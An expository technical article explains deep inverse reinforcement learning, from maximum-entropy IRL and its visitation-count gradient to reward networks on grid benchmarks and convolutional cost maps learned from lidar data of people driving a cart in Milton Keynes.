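# Deep inverse reinforcement learning with neural network reward functions

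## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the limits of linear rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm starts with a recording of an expert, such as someone driving a car or flying a model helicopter, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would make sense. Early methods built the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Deep IRL replaces the sum with a neural network that takes raw or lightly processed observations as input, such as a laser scan or an aerial photograph.

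One reason to infer rewards from behaviour is that they are awkward to write by hand. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. A designer can give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, but a good merge also needs a safe gap ahead and behind, and each added term has to be tuned against the others. The second reason, which goes back to Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who introduced IRL, is that a reward should transfer to new conditions better than a rule of behaviour. If the vehicle starts to respond a little differently, a copied rule for what to do in each situation may be useless, while a description of what the driver wants still holds. This second claim is much less secure when the reward is a neural network.

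### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Most IRL papers describe the expert's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the expert. Roboticists tend to use cost, which is reward with its sign reversed, so their planners minimise cost instead of maximising reward.

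The inverse problem is then: given everything in the MDP except r, plus a set of demonstrations, find the r that best explains them.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Doubling every reward does not change the expert's decisions, and neither does potential-based shaping, a family of reward changes that matters later for transfer. A handful of demonstrations also covers only some of the states, which leaves the rewards elsewhere almost unconstrained. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. More data would cover more states, but even the expert's complete policy would not determine a single reward.

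Comparing a learned reward with the true one, number by number, is therefore a poor way to judge its quality. Researchers usually report the expected value difference instead. They find the best policy under the learned reward, score it with the true reward, and subtract that score from the score of the best policy under the true reward. A difference of zero means the learned reward leads to optimal behaviour. This measure requires knowing the true reward, which researchers do when they set the task themselves, even if people give the demonstrations, but not when they record taxi drivers at work.

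### The maximum-entropy model

An algorithm needs some principle for choosing among all these rewards, and it has to cope with experts who make mistakes. The principle that much of deep IRL inherits comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each state by a vector of features f(s), which for a stretch of road might hold its speed category and number of lanes, and they take the reward to be linear:

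r(s) = θ · f(s)

with one weight in θ for each feature. A trajectory's feature count is the sum of f(s) along it. Abbeel and Ng had earlier proposed looking for behaviour whose average feature counts match those of the demonstrations. If the reward really is linear, equal counts guarantee equal reward. But many different mixtures of behaviour match the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues take the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one that still matches, because any other would build in a preference for which the data give no grounds. That distribution has a simple form:

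P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory and R(τ) is its total reward. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory (or an integral, if trajectories are continuous), and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore gives a driver's slightly worse route a slightly lower probability than the best one, whereas assuming strictly optimal behaviour would give it a probability of zero.

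The model also rules out the all-zero reward in most cases, because that reward makes every trajectory equally likely and so poorly explains someone who drives home the same way each night. Some ambiguity remains. If all trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every state multiplies exp(R) and Z by the same factor, which leaves the trajectory probabilities unchanged.

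The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities and assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, so the result is an approximation.

Learning means choosing θ so that the demonstrations are as probable as possible. The gradient of their average log-likelihood is

∇L(θ) = f_demo − Σ_s D(s) f(s)

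where f_demo is the average feature count of the demonstrations and D(s) is the visitation frequency of state s, the expected number of times the model's trajectories pass through it. So the gradient is the demonstrations' feature counts minus the model's expected feature counts.

For example, suppose a driver can take route A, with no hard left turns, or route B, with two, and the number of hard lefts is the only feature. The driver takes A in nine of ten recorded trips, so the demonstrations average 0.2 hard lefts. At θ = 0 the model gives both routes equal probability, so the expected number of hard lefts is 1. The gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which lowers θ, the weight on hard lefts. The gradient reaches zero at θ ≈ −1.1, where the model gives route B a probability of 0.1 and the expected number of hard lefts matches the 0.2 in the data.

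Real road networks have too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming. A backward pass from the end of the trip computes the probability of each action in each state, and a forward pass from the starting position uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. When transitions are deterministic and the reward is linear, the problem is also convex, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

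They tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Each segment had 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Linear rewards are a serious baseline, because with sensible features they predict real people's behaviour fairly well.

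### What a weighted sum cannot express

A reward that is a weighted sum of features gives each feature the same weight in every state. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, test a driver who goes as fast as possible but avoids exceeding double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. A linear reward with one weight for speed and another for closeness to the police can reward or penalise each, but it cannot make speed good on the open road and bad beside a police car.

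The same gap appears in Objectworld, a grid task from the same paper with scattered coloured objects. In one version, a cell is worth 1 if it is close to both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 if it is close to colour 1 alone, and 0 otherwise. A linear reward that fits the cells near one colour or neither must give colour 1 a weight of −2 and colour 2 a weight of 0. It therefore gives a cell near both colours −2 instead of its true value of 1, which rates the best cells the same as the worst.

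An engineer can fix either case by adding a feature for the combination "fast and near police". But the engineer must already know which combination matters, and therefore much of the reward.

Linear rewards are even more limited when the features are raw observations. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues asked a person to draw good routes on overhead photographs and tried to learn a cost function that reproduced them. The features were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. No weighted sum of these features picks out a road. The best linear cost function was high nearly everywhere, so the planner went almost straight from start to goal.

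Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks to be hard for linear methods, and they expect linear methods to do about as well as theirs when the right features are already known. The case against linear rewards is therefore mostly that a person has to find those features first.

### Nonlinear rewards before deep networks

Ratliff and colleagues handed part of that work to a classifier. Their starting point is maximum margin planning, which looks for a cost under which the demonstrated path is cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. The boosted version goes in rounds:

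1. Plan a path with the current cost, with a discount on straying from the demonstration.
2. Label the feature vectors along the planned path +1 (cost should rise) and those along the demonstrated path −1 (cost should fall).
3. Train a classifier or regression tree on these labels.
4. Run it over every cell of every map, add its output as a new feature, and refit.

On the overhead photographs, the first feature that boosting produced was largely a road detector. The boosted cost even beat a linear cost with extra features hand-engineered for the imagery.

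Planners such as A* need positive costs, and the method kept them positive by running the linear algorithm inside every boosting round. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell later judged this approach harder to implement and slower to converge than their newer variant. The method also handles experts' mistakes poorly. It needs a cost function that makes the demonstrations clearly better than every alternative, which often doesn't exist for human drivers, and it has no probability model to account for the mistakes.

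In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim kept the reward as a weighted sum of features but learned the features. An expert supplies yes-or-no features, and the algorithm joins them into logical conjunctions ("near colour 1 and not near colour 2"). A prior over the conjunctions lets their number vary while favouring small sets. In Objectworld the method found four, and the two with the largest weights were the two clauses of the true rule. A person can read a reward in this form, unlike one represented by a neural network.

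Choi and Kim's method predicted 48.7% of route distance correctly on 500 real San Francisco taxi trips, against 42.8% for the linear maximum-entropy model. Most of that improvement seems to come from something other than the nonlinearity, because a Bayesian method that used only the original features, with no conjunctions, reached 46.9%.

Conjunctions also run out quickly when a reward depends on counting. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid task called Binaryworld to show this. Every cell is red or blue, and a cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3×3 neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. They put the number of conjunctions needed at 2⁹ = 512, one for each colour pattern. Skipping the patterns worth zero brings it down to 252, which is still hopeless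 for a rule that fits in one sentence. (Wulfmeier and colleagues were promoting a rival method and designed the task themselves, but the counting argument stands on its own.)

Levine and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs get similar outputs. The kernel, a formula, measures how similar two feature vectors are, and the algorithm learns how much each feature counts towards similarity. It also learns reward values at a chosen set of reference states, called inducing points, and uses them to estimate the rewards of all other states. On a 32×32 Objectworld, 16 demonstrations were enough to learn rewards that performed as well as the true one. On the police task, the method did only modestly better than other methods on its training road, at least with yes-or-no features, but it did much better on new roads because the other methods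 had learned rewards that fitted the demonstrations without depending on the right features.

The Gaussian process requires the algorithm to invert a matrix at every step of training, with one row and one column for each inducing point. Doubling the points makes the inversion take roughly eight times as much computation, and a more intricate reward needs more points. The fit can also settle in a local optimum, so Levine and colleagues restarted it from random positions. In Binaryworld, a neighbourhood with four blue cells and one with five can differ in a single feature and have opposite rewards, but a kernel built on similarity treats them as nearly identical. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the Gaussian process was too smooth there and made errors on unseen patterns.

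A reward network, meaning a neural network that maps a state or observation to a reward, avoids the kernel matrix, and the computation needed to evaluate it does not depend on how many demonstrations it was trained on. Its capacity, the range of functions it can represent, grows with its size and depth. However, as Ratliff and colleagues note, when rewards are nonlinear, matching feature counts no longer guarantees matching reward. For example, two drives that each include ten seconds at top speed and ten seconds beside a police car have the same feature counts, but the driver in the police task would value them very differently if those ten seconds coincided in only one of the drives.

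The maximum-entropy model also works with a neural network reward, since nothing in exp(R)/Z requires R to be linear. Z is hard to compute because it sums over every trajectory the expert might have taken. When the states form a grid small enough to sweep, dynamic programming gives the exact visitation frequencies, and the network trains on the difference between the expert's frequencies and the model's. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has no such grid, so researchers estimate Z from sampled trajectories. Other methods avoid Z. They plan with the current cost, measure how far the plan is from the demonstration, and backpropagate that error through the planner to the network's weights.

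## Training a reward network with visitation counts

Wulfmeier and colleagues showed how to train a reward network when the states are few enough to list. They backpropagate the difference between demonstrated and expected state visits through the network to update its weights.

### The gradient

Suppose for a moment that there is no network, and that the algorithm can adjust the reward r(s) of each state separately. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

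L = R_demo − log Z

where R_demo is the average total reward of the demonstrations. A trajectory's total reward includes r(s) once for every visit to s. If r(s) goes up by a small amount, R_demo therefore goes up by that amount times D_demo(s), the average number of visits to s in the demonstrations.

For the second term, recall that Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories. If n(τ, s) is the number of times τ visits s, then

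∂ log Z / ∂r(s) = Σ_τ n(τ, s) · exp(R(τ)) / Z = Σ_τ n(τ, s) · P(τ)

The right-hand side is the expected number of visits to s under the model, which is the visitation frequency D(s). Subtracting one derivative from the other gives

∂L/∂r(s) = D_demo(s) − D(s)

The reward of a state should rise if the experts visit it more often than the model does, and fall if they visit it less often.

Now let a network with weights θ compute the rewards. Changing one weight changes the rewards of many states at once, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

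∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (D_demo(s) − D(s)) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

The first factor depends only on behaviour. The second, ∂r(s)/∂θ, is what backpropagation computes for any neural network, so an engineer can change the architecture without changing the rest of the algorithm. If the reward is linear, ∂r(s)/∂θ is just the feature vector f(s), and the formula becomes the feature-count gradient of Ziebart and colleagues. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the linear method is the special case of a network with one linear output and no bias term.

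This differs from supervised learning, where someone supplies the right output for each input and the error is the gap between that and the network's output. Nobody knows the right reward for a patch of ground. The count difference gives only a direction in which to adjust the reward, and it changes every time the rewards change, because the model's expected behaviour changes with them.

The derivation above assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same gradient for random outcomes and for any differentiable reward, linear or not. They use a variant of the model, maximum causal entropy, in which the probability of an action depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. (The derivation treats the transitions in the demonstrations as if they followed the true probabilities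 exactly, which is only approximately true of a finite data set.)

The variant matters because simply multiplying exp(R) by the transition probabilities makes the modelled expert too willing to take risks. If a trajectory depends on a chance event with probability 0.1, its weight is multiplied by 0.1, which is equivalent to losing 2.3 units of reward. When the reward at the end is much larger than that, the model predicts that the expert will try the risky shortcut, as though the expert could control the outcome of the chance event.

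### One round of training

Wulfmeier and colleagues repeat five steps until the rewards settle.

1. **Forward pass.** The network computes a reward for every state from that state's features.
2. **Soft value iteration.** Dynamic programming turns the rewards into a policy.
3. **Policy propagation.** The algorithm follows that policy forward from the start and adds up the expected visits to each state.
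4. **Count difference.** It subtracts the expected visits from the demonstrated ones.
5. **Weight update.** Backpropagation carries the differences into the weights, and the algorithm takes a gradient step with weight decay.

Soft value iteration computes a value V(s) for each state and a value Q(s, a) for each action in it:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

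Ordinary value iteration sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a), while the log of the sum of exponentials gives a softened maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the ordinary maximum is 1 and the soft one is 1.31, and the policy π takes the better action 73% of the time. If the Q-values are 10 and 0, the soft maximum is almost exactly 10, and the policy takes the worse action about once in 22,000 tries. The more value a mistake loses, the less often the modelled expert makes it. Because Q averages V over the possible next states, the expert also doesn't assume that the best one will occur.

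The algorithm starts with V at zero in the goal state and minus infinity everywhere else, then sweeps over all the states until no value changes by more than a small threshold. Gleave and Toyer show that when the environment is deterministic and the start state is fixed, Z equals exp(V) at the start state. The sweeps therefore sum over every possible trajectory without listing them.

Policy propagation works in the opposite direction, forward from the starting state. The algorithm gives that state a probability of 1, then moves the probability from state to state according to the policy and the transition probabilities. It deletes any probability that reaches the goal, so that a finished trip doesn't keep adding visits. The sum of a state's probabilities over all time steps is D(s), the expected number of visits to that state.

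In the last step, weight decay pulls every weight towards zero by an amount proportional to its size:

θ ← θ + α (∂L/∂θ − λθ)

Here α is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. Wulfmeier and colleagues derive the decay from a prior probability over the weights, which they add to the log-likelihood. Without the prior, only the data limits how complicated the reward can become.

Most of the work is in steps 2 and 3, because each update to the weights needs a new plan for the whole world.

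### A worked example with three routes

Suppose someone walking home at night can take one of three streets. The first is deserted (f = 0), the second moderately busy (f = 1) and the third crowded (f = 2). The walker takes them on 10%, 80% and 10% of nights, respectively. Each street is one state, so its visitation frequency is the probability of taking it.

A linear reward r = θf can only rise or fall steadily as streets get busier. At θ = 0, the model takes each of the three streets (f = 0, 1 and 2) a third of the time, so the average f is 1. The demonstrations have the same average, 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and because the linear problem is concave, no linear reward can do better than θ = 0. The model still takes each street a third of the time, although the walker picks the middle one 80% of the time.

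Now take a small network:

r = w₁ ReLU(f) + w₂ ReLU(f − 1)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, the reward rises from the first street to the second and falls again at the third.

| | Deserted | Moderately busy | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature f | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share in the demonstrations | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear model's probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
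| Network's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network model's probability | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Gradient for the reward | −0.112 | +0.224 | −0.112 |

The probabilities are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(0) = 1, each divided by their sum, Z = 4.718. The bottom row is the second row minus the fifth. The middle street's reward should go up, and the other two streets' rewards should go down.

The network cannot change the three rewards independently, because it has only w₁ and w₂ to work with (leaving the hidden units fixed for now). Each output weight's gradient is the sum, over the streets, of the reward gradient times the output of that weight's hidden unit. The first unit outputs 0, 1 and 2 for the three streets, and the second outputs 0, 0 and 1:

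∂L/∂w₁ = (−0.112 × 0) + (0.224 × 1) + (−0.112 × 2) = 0

∂L/∂w₂ = (−0.112 × 0) + (0.224 × 0) + (−0.112 × 1) = −0.112

So w₁ doesn't change at first. Raising it would raise the middle street's reward, but it would raise the crowded street's reward twice as much, and the two effects on the gradient cancel. Only w₂ changes, falling to −2.112 with a step size of 1 and no weight decay, which lowers the crowded street's reward to −0.112. This makes the crowded street less probable under the model, so in the next round the effects no longer cancel and the gradient for w₁ is about +0.023. Both weights keep changing until w₁ is about 2.08 and w₂ about −4.16. The rewards are then 0, 2.08 and 0, and the model's probabilities are exactly 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

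Weight decay would stop it a little short of that. With λ = 0.01, the first update would change w₁ by −0.01 and w₂ by −0.092 instead of −0.112.

### What the linear case had and the network does not

The log-likelihood of a linear reward is concave in the weights, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes this concavity for the version with soft value iteration.

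With a network, L is still concave in the rewards, because R_demo is linear in them and log Z is convex. But the rewards are no longer a linear function of the weights, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best weights. In the example, training only w₁ and w₂ keeps the guarantee, because with fixed hidden units the network is a linear reward with two new features. Once training also changes the hidden units, it can get stuck. Suppose the second unit had started as ReLU(f − 3), which outputs zero on all three streets, and w₁ had started at 0. Every gradient in the network would then be zero, and the model would keep giving each street a probability of one third, even though other weights for the same network fit the data perfectly. Random starting weights make this exact case unlikely, but they don't restore the guarantee.

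The original maximum-entropy argument for the model also no longer applies, because a network whose features change during training has no fixed feature counts to match. Gleave and Toyer justify the model by maximum likelihood instead. They also observe that nonlinear rewards seem to work well in practice, which is a weaker kind of support.

Two requirements of the linear method remain. The algorithm must know the transition probabilities, because steps 2 and 3 both use them. If they are unknown, researchers can estimate Z from sampled trajectories instead. The algorithm must also be able to visit every state in memory. A computer can easily handle the 1,024 states of a 32×32 grid, but a robot arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 10¹⁴ states. Ten years after Wulfmeier and colleagues' paper, *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the partition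 function as the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL in large or continuous domains.

Computing exact visitation frequencies is feasible for road networks. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did so for the streets of Porto, with 292,604 road segments as states. Training one model took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. Their reward was linear, with 14 features, but they note that their dynamic program would also work with a neural network reward. In the worst case, the program's running time is proportional to the number of actions, the length of the longest demonstration, and the square of the number of states.

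Snoswell and colleagues also found that the algorithms Ziebart published in 2008 and 2010 compute the visitation frequencies only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. On FrozenLake, a slippery 16-cell grid, they trained on 50 demonstrations and measured how much value the resulting policies lost relative to the optimal one, summed over all states. This loss averaged 55.2 for the exact method, and 634.0 and 596.7 for the two older algorithms. This is one tiny environment, and the criticism does not cover Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm, which computes the counts differently. But a reward network learns about the expert only through the count difference, so errors in the counts cause errors in the reward.

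Some of the remaining error came from the demonstrations. Even an optimal policy reaches FrozenLake's goal in only about 82% of episodes, because the ice is slippery. When Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful episodes, the loss fell to zero.

### Objectworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on two grid tasks with known rewards. Both are toy problems from early work on deep IRL. They measure whether a network can recover a nonlinear rule from behaviour, but not whether it can learn what a person wants.

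The first was Objectworld, on a 32×32 grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. The reward again depended on whether a cell was within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object of colour 2. The features were either the distances from the cell to the nearest object of each colour or, in a second version, binary values indicating whether an object of each colour was closer than some threshold.

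The demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, with 30% of the actions replaced by random ones. This puts a maximum-entropy method at a slight disadvantage, because it assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, but random actions are equally common however much reward they lose.

The network had two hidden layers of ReLU units and computed each cell's reward from that cell's features alone, with the same weights for every cell. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared it with the linear maximum-entropy method and the Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues. They scored each method by its expected value difference on the training map and on new random maps, where a reward function that fit only the training map would do badly.

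The linear method did poorly. The Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network needed more but caught up as the number grew. The pattern was the same for both kinds of features, on the training maps and on the new ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not run Choi and Kim's conjunction method here, but they cite Choi and Kim's own results, in which it performed about as well as the Gaussian process.

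On Objectworld, the network matched the older nonlinear methods but used more data. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that the extra data won't matter for robots that collect their own. This is true of sensor recordings, but a demonstration also needs an expert. Their argument is fair for cars, which people drive all day anyway, but poor for tasks that an expert would have to perform just to provide demonstrations.

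Wulfmeier and colleagues also added colours that had no effect on the reward. Both methods performed well despite these distractors, but the network overfitted slightly more as their number increased. The researchers attribute this to the network's capacity, some of which goes into fitting noise in the irrelevant features, and suggest stronger regularisation. They left out the plots for lack of space, so readers cannot check from the paper how slight the overfitting was.

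*CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) later ran deep maximum-entropy IRL on a smaller Objectworld, a 10×10 grid where each action had a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different random direction. The learned reward was too high in several places and tended to be negative in cells that the demonstrations rarely crossed. Kusari was promoting a different method, showed the rewards for only one map, and used someone else's code unmodified, so this isn't strong evidence about how often these errors occur.

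The gradient does explain the second observation, though. If no demonstration visits a state, D_demo(s) is zero and the gradient for its reward is −D(s), which is never positive. The training signal in that state can only lower the reward. The reward stays up only if the network has learned, from states with similar features, that such places are good. An expert who never went somewhere and an expert who avoided it look the same in the counts, at least until the model's own visits there drop to zero. (The minus sign itself means little, because a constant added to every reward often changes nothing.)

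### Binaryworld

The methods differed more clearly on Binaryworld, where the reward depends on the number of blue cells in the 3×3 neighbourhood. Each state has nine binary features, one for the colour of each cell, and no single feature carries much information about the reward.

The network had a much lower expected value difference than the linear method, the Gaussian process and the conjunction method on both training maps and new ones. With 128 demonstrations, its reconstructed reward map was close to the true one. The Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations to do well.

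The rule is awkward for a kernel or a list of conjunctions, but it is easy to write as a network. If c is the number of blue cells, then

r = ReLU(c − 3) − 3 ReLU(c − 4) + 3 ReLU(c − 5) − ReLU(c − 6)

equals 1 at c = 4, −1 at c = 5 and 0 at every other count. Four hidden units are enough, each of which adds up the nine inputs with equal weights. A network that finds something like this gets unseen patterns right automatically, because it depends only on the count. Nobody has shown that the trained network found this particular solution, but the existence of such a compact one makes its good results on new maps less surprising.

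*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) also reports that linear methods fail on Binaryworld. An ordinary Gaussian process did acceptably on the training maps but poorly on new ones. The paper's method stacks two Gaussian processes, so that the first learns new features for the second, and it did much better on the new maps. States with the same reward were scattered among the others in the original features but formed clear clusters in the learned ones.

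Jin and colleagues did not test a neural network, so we can't compare the two approaches directly. Their result suggests that the advantage on Binaryworld comes from learning intermediate features, and that neural networks are one way to learn them. They chose Gaussian processes partly because they expected most deep models to need too much data for IRL, which fits what Wulfmeier and colleagues saw on Objectworld.

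### Learning from the raw map

All these tests used precomputed features, such as the distance to each colour, that already captured the spatial relationships the network needed. Wulfmeier and colleagues then replaced these features with only the contents of each cell, so the network had to learn those relationships itself.

The network for this test was convolutional and had five layers. The first two had 3×3 filters, so each output depends on a cell and its eight neighbours. Together, these two layers make a cell's reward depend on the 5×5 block around it. That is more than enough for Binaryworld, but Objectworld's rule depends on objects up to 3 cells away, and a 5×5 block reaches only 2. Unless the distances were different in this test, the network could only have approximated Objectworld's true reward.

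With few demonstrations, this version did worse than the one with ready-made features because it had more weights to train. With more demonstrations, its expected value difference approached that of the ready-made features on both tasks. It could not beat them, because the true reward was calculated from those features. Wulfmeier and colleagues expect learned features to matter more for real images, where compressing the data by hand loses information. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not test this, but *Watch This* (2016) applied the same gradient to sensor measurements from urban streets.

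The method has changed little since. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*, use the same difference in visitation counts and the same weight regularisation to teach a simulated boat to dock. Their network combines maps of the surroundings with the boat's velocity and outputs a reward for each cell of a 4-metre square around the boat. They trained it on 500 trajectories and tested it on 50 others. In their examples, the expected visits lead mainly towards an empty berth, although in one, a fainter path also leads towards an occupied berth. They describe the behaviour as human-like, but their expert was a path-planning program, and they report no score for how closely the boat's routes match the expert's.

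## Convolutional networks that turn sensor readings into cost maps

A vehicle that plans its own path needs a cost map, a grid over the ground in which each cell holds the cost of driving through it. Engineers usually write the rule that produces the map, for example by giving a high cost to any cell where the measured heights vary a lot. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner instead trained a network to produce the map from laser scans. They used recordings of people driving as the data and the difference in visitation counts as the training signal.

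### Why the network is fully convolutional

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over a grid and applies the same weights at every position. Networks that classify whole images usually end in fully connected layers, which combine all positions into one answer, such as "cat". A fully convolutional network leaves those layers out, so its output is another grid, with as many cells as the input if the edges are padded. The network takes a map of measurements and returns a map of costs for the same ground, which a planner can use directly.

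The cost of a cell depends only on its receptive field, the patch of input that the filters cover around that cell. This patch has to be larger than the vehicle because the planner treats the vehicle as a single point, so a low cost should mean that the whole vehicle fits when its centre is in that cell. Hand-made cost maps get the same effect by expanding every obstacle by the vehicle's radius.

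Sharing the weights also keeps the network small. The grid in *Watch This* has 100 × 100 cells with three measurements in each. A single fully connected layer from all the measurements to all the costs would have 300 million weights, while a 5×5 filter over the three measurements has 75. What the network learns from a kerb in one part of the map also applies to similar kerbs elsewhere.

One backward pass corrects the costs of all cells at once. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to cutting out every cell's receptive field and training on all the patches as one batch. The single pass requires less computation because neighbouring patches overlap and the network computes the shared parts only once.

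### A year of driving in Milton Keynes

The vehicle in *Watch This* was a modified electric golf cart. Over a year, 13 people drove it every two weeks on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England, and covered more than 120 km. They had to avoid trees, bollards, bike racks, kerbs, stairs and pedestrians.

Two lidars, which measure distances with lasers, scanned the surroundings. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner projected the laser points onto a 25 m × 25 m grid of 0.25 m cells. For each cell, they recorded the mean and variance of the points' heights and whether the cell was visible in any scan.

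A stereo camera tracked the cart's movement. The researchers cut the recordings into over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m each and converted them into steps between cells. They also removed repeated cells, because otherwise waiting for someone to pass would look like a strong preference for standing still.

These trajectories overlap. They total about 375 km, three times the distance driven, so an average stretch of path appears in three of them, each time with a scan from a different position. The researchers found that the extra viewpoints improved performance significantly. But they split the trajectories at random, 95% for training and 5% for testing, so most test trajectories probably share ground with training ones. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the network handles new views of familiar places than of how it would do in another city.

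### Two branches at different scales

Laser points thin out with distance, so the same kerb produces a dense line of points at 3 m and only a few at 12 m. This variation is difficult for a network that applies the same filters everywhere. The researchers' standard network, a plain sequence of convolutional layers, had trouble where the scans were sparse.

The second network added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of cells, so a feature can shift slightly without changing the result. This made the costs smoother in the sparse areas, but pooling also discards a feature's exact position, and a few tens of centimetres matter when the cart has to fit between two bollards.

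The third network, called multi-scale, has two parallel branches, one with pooling and one without. It concatenates their outputs, stacking them as separate channels for later layers to combine. Deep Jet, the image-labelling network that inspired this design, adds the outputs of its branches instead. Adding works there because matching channels represent the same thing in each branch, such as the score for "road". In the cost network, the channels of the two branches represent different things, so adding them would lose information that concatenation keeps. For example, if one branch outputs 0.2 and the other 0.8, the sum is the same as for 0.8 and 0.2, and later layers could not tell the two cases apart.

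### Predicting where people drive

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner compared the three networks with the hand-made cost function their research vehicles used at the time. This function marked cells with a large height variance as obstacles, expanded the obstacles by the cart's radius, and labelled unseen cells as unknown.

They used three measures, and lower is better for each. The negative log-likelihood is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the path the person drove. The path distance (a modified Hausdorff distance) measures how far paths sampled from the model are from the driven one. The false negative rate is the share of driven paths that the map wrongly classifies as blocked.

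| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Path distance | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 0.471 |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 0.441 |
| Multi-scale, one lidar miscalibrated | 69.35 | 0.267 | 0.525 |
| Hand-made, one lidar miscalibrated | 89.40 | 0.432 | 0.971 |

The log-likelihoods are easier to interpret per step. If a 15 m path takes about 60 steps, the multi-scale network gives each of the driver's steps a probability of roughly 0.34, compared with 0.27 for the hand-made map. This is an improvement, but it still leaves much of each driver's path unexplained.

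The likelihood comparison also favours the networks because they are trained to maximise likelihood. Doubling every cost in a map makes the model assign much more probability to the same best path, so a hand-made map with arbitrary units can get a poor likelihood even if it ranks the paths correctly. The path distance is somewhat fairer because it compares the paths themselves, and on that measure the multi-scale network was 30% better than the hand-made map.

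### How the threshold determines the error rate

The researchers had no true costs to compare the maps against, so they tested the maps on paths they knew to be free or blocked. Every path that a person had driven was free of collisions. For blocked paths, they made artificial paths that run into something and used the lidar and camera data to confirm the collisions. They classified a path as blocked if its cost on the map was above a threshold.

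For each network, they set this threshold low enough to reject every artificial collision path. This choice forces the false positive rate to zero and raises the false negative rate.

The threshold depends only on the collision path with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose four driven paths cost 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four collision paths cost 2.5, 7, 8 and 9. A threshold low enough to reject the collision path at 2.5 also rejects the driven paths at 3 and 4, which gives a false negative rate of 0.5. Without that collision path, the rate could be zero.

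The pooling network's rate of 1.000 means only that the network gave at least one collision path a cost no higher than that of the lowest-cost driven path. It still predicted people's driving almost as well as the standard network did. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner report that false positive rates below 5% were often easy to reach, and that removing the last few false positives caused most of the false negatives. However, rating even one collision path as low-cost is a problem for a vehicle driving among pedestrians.

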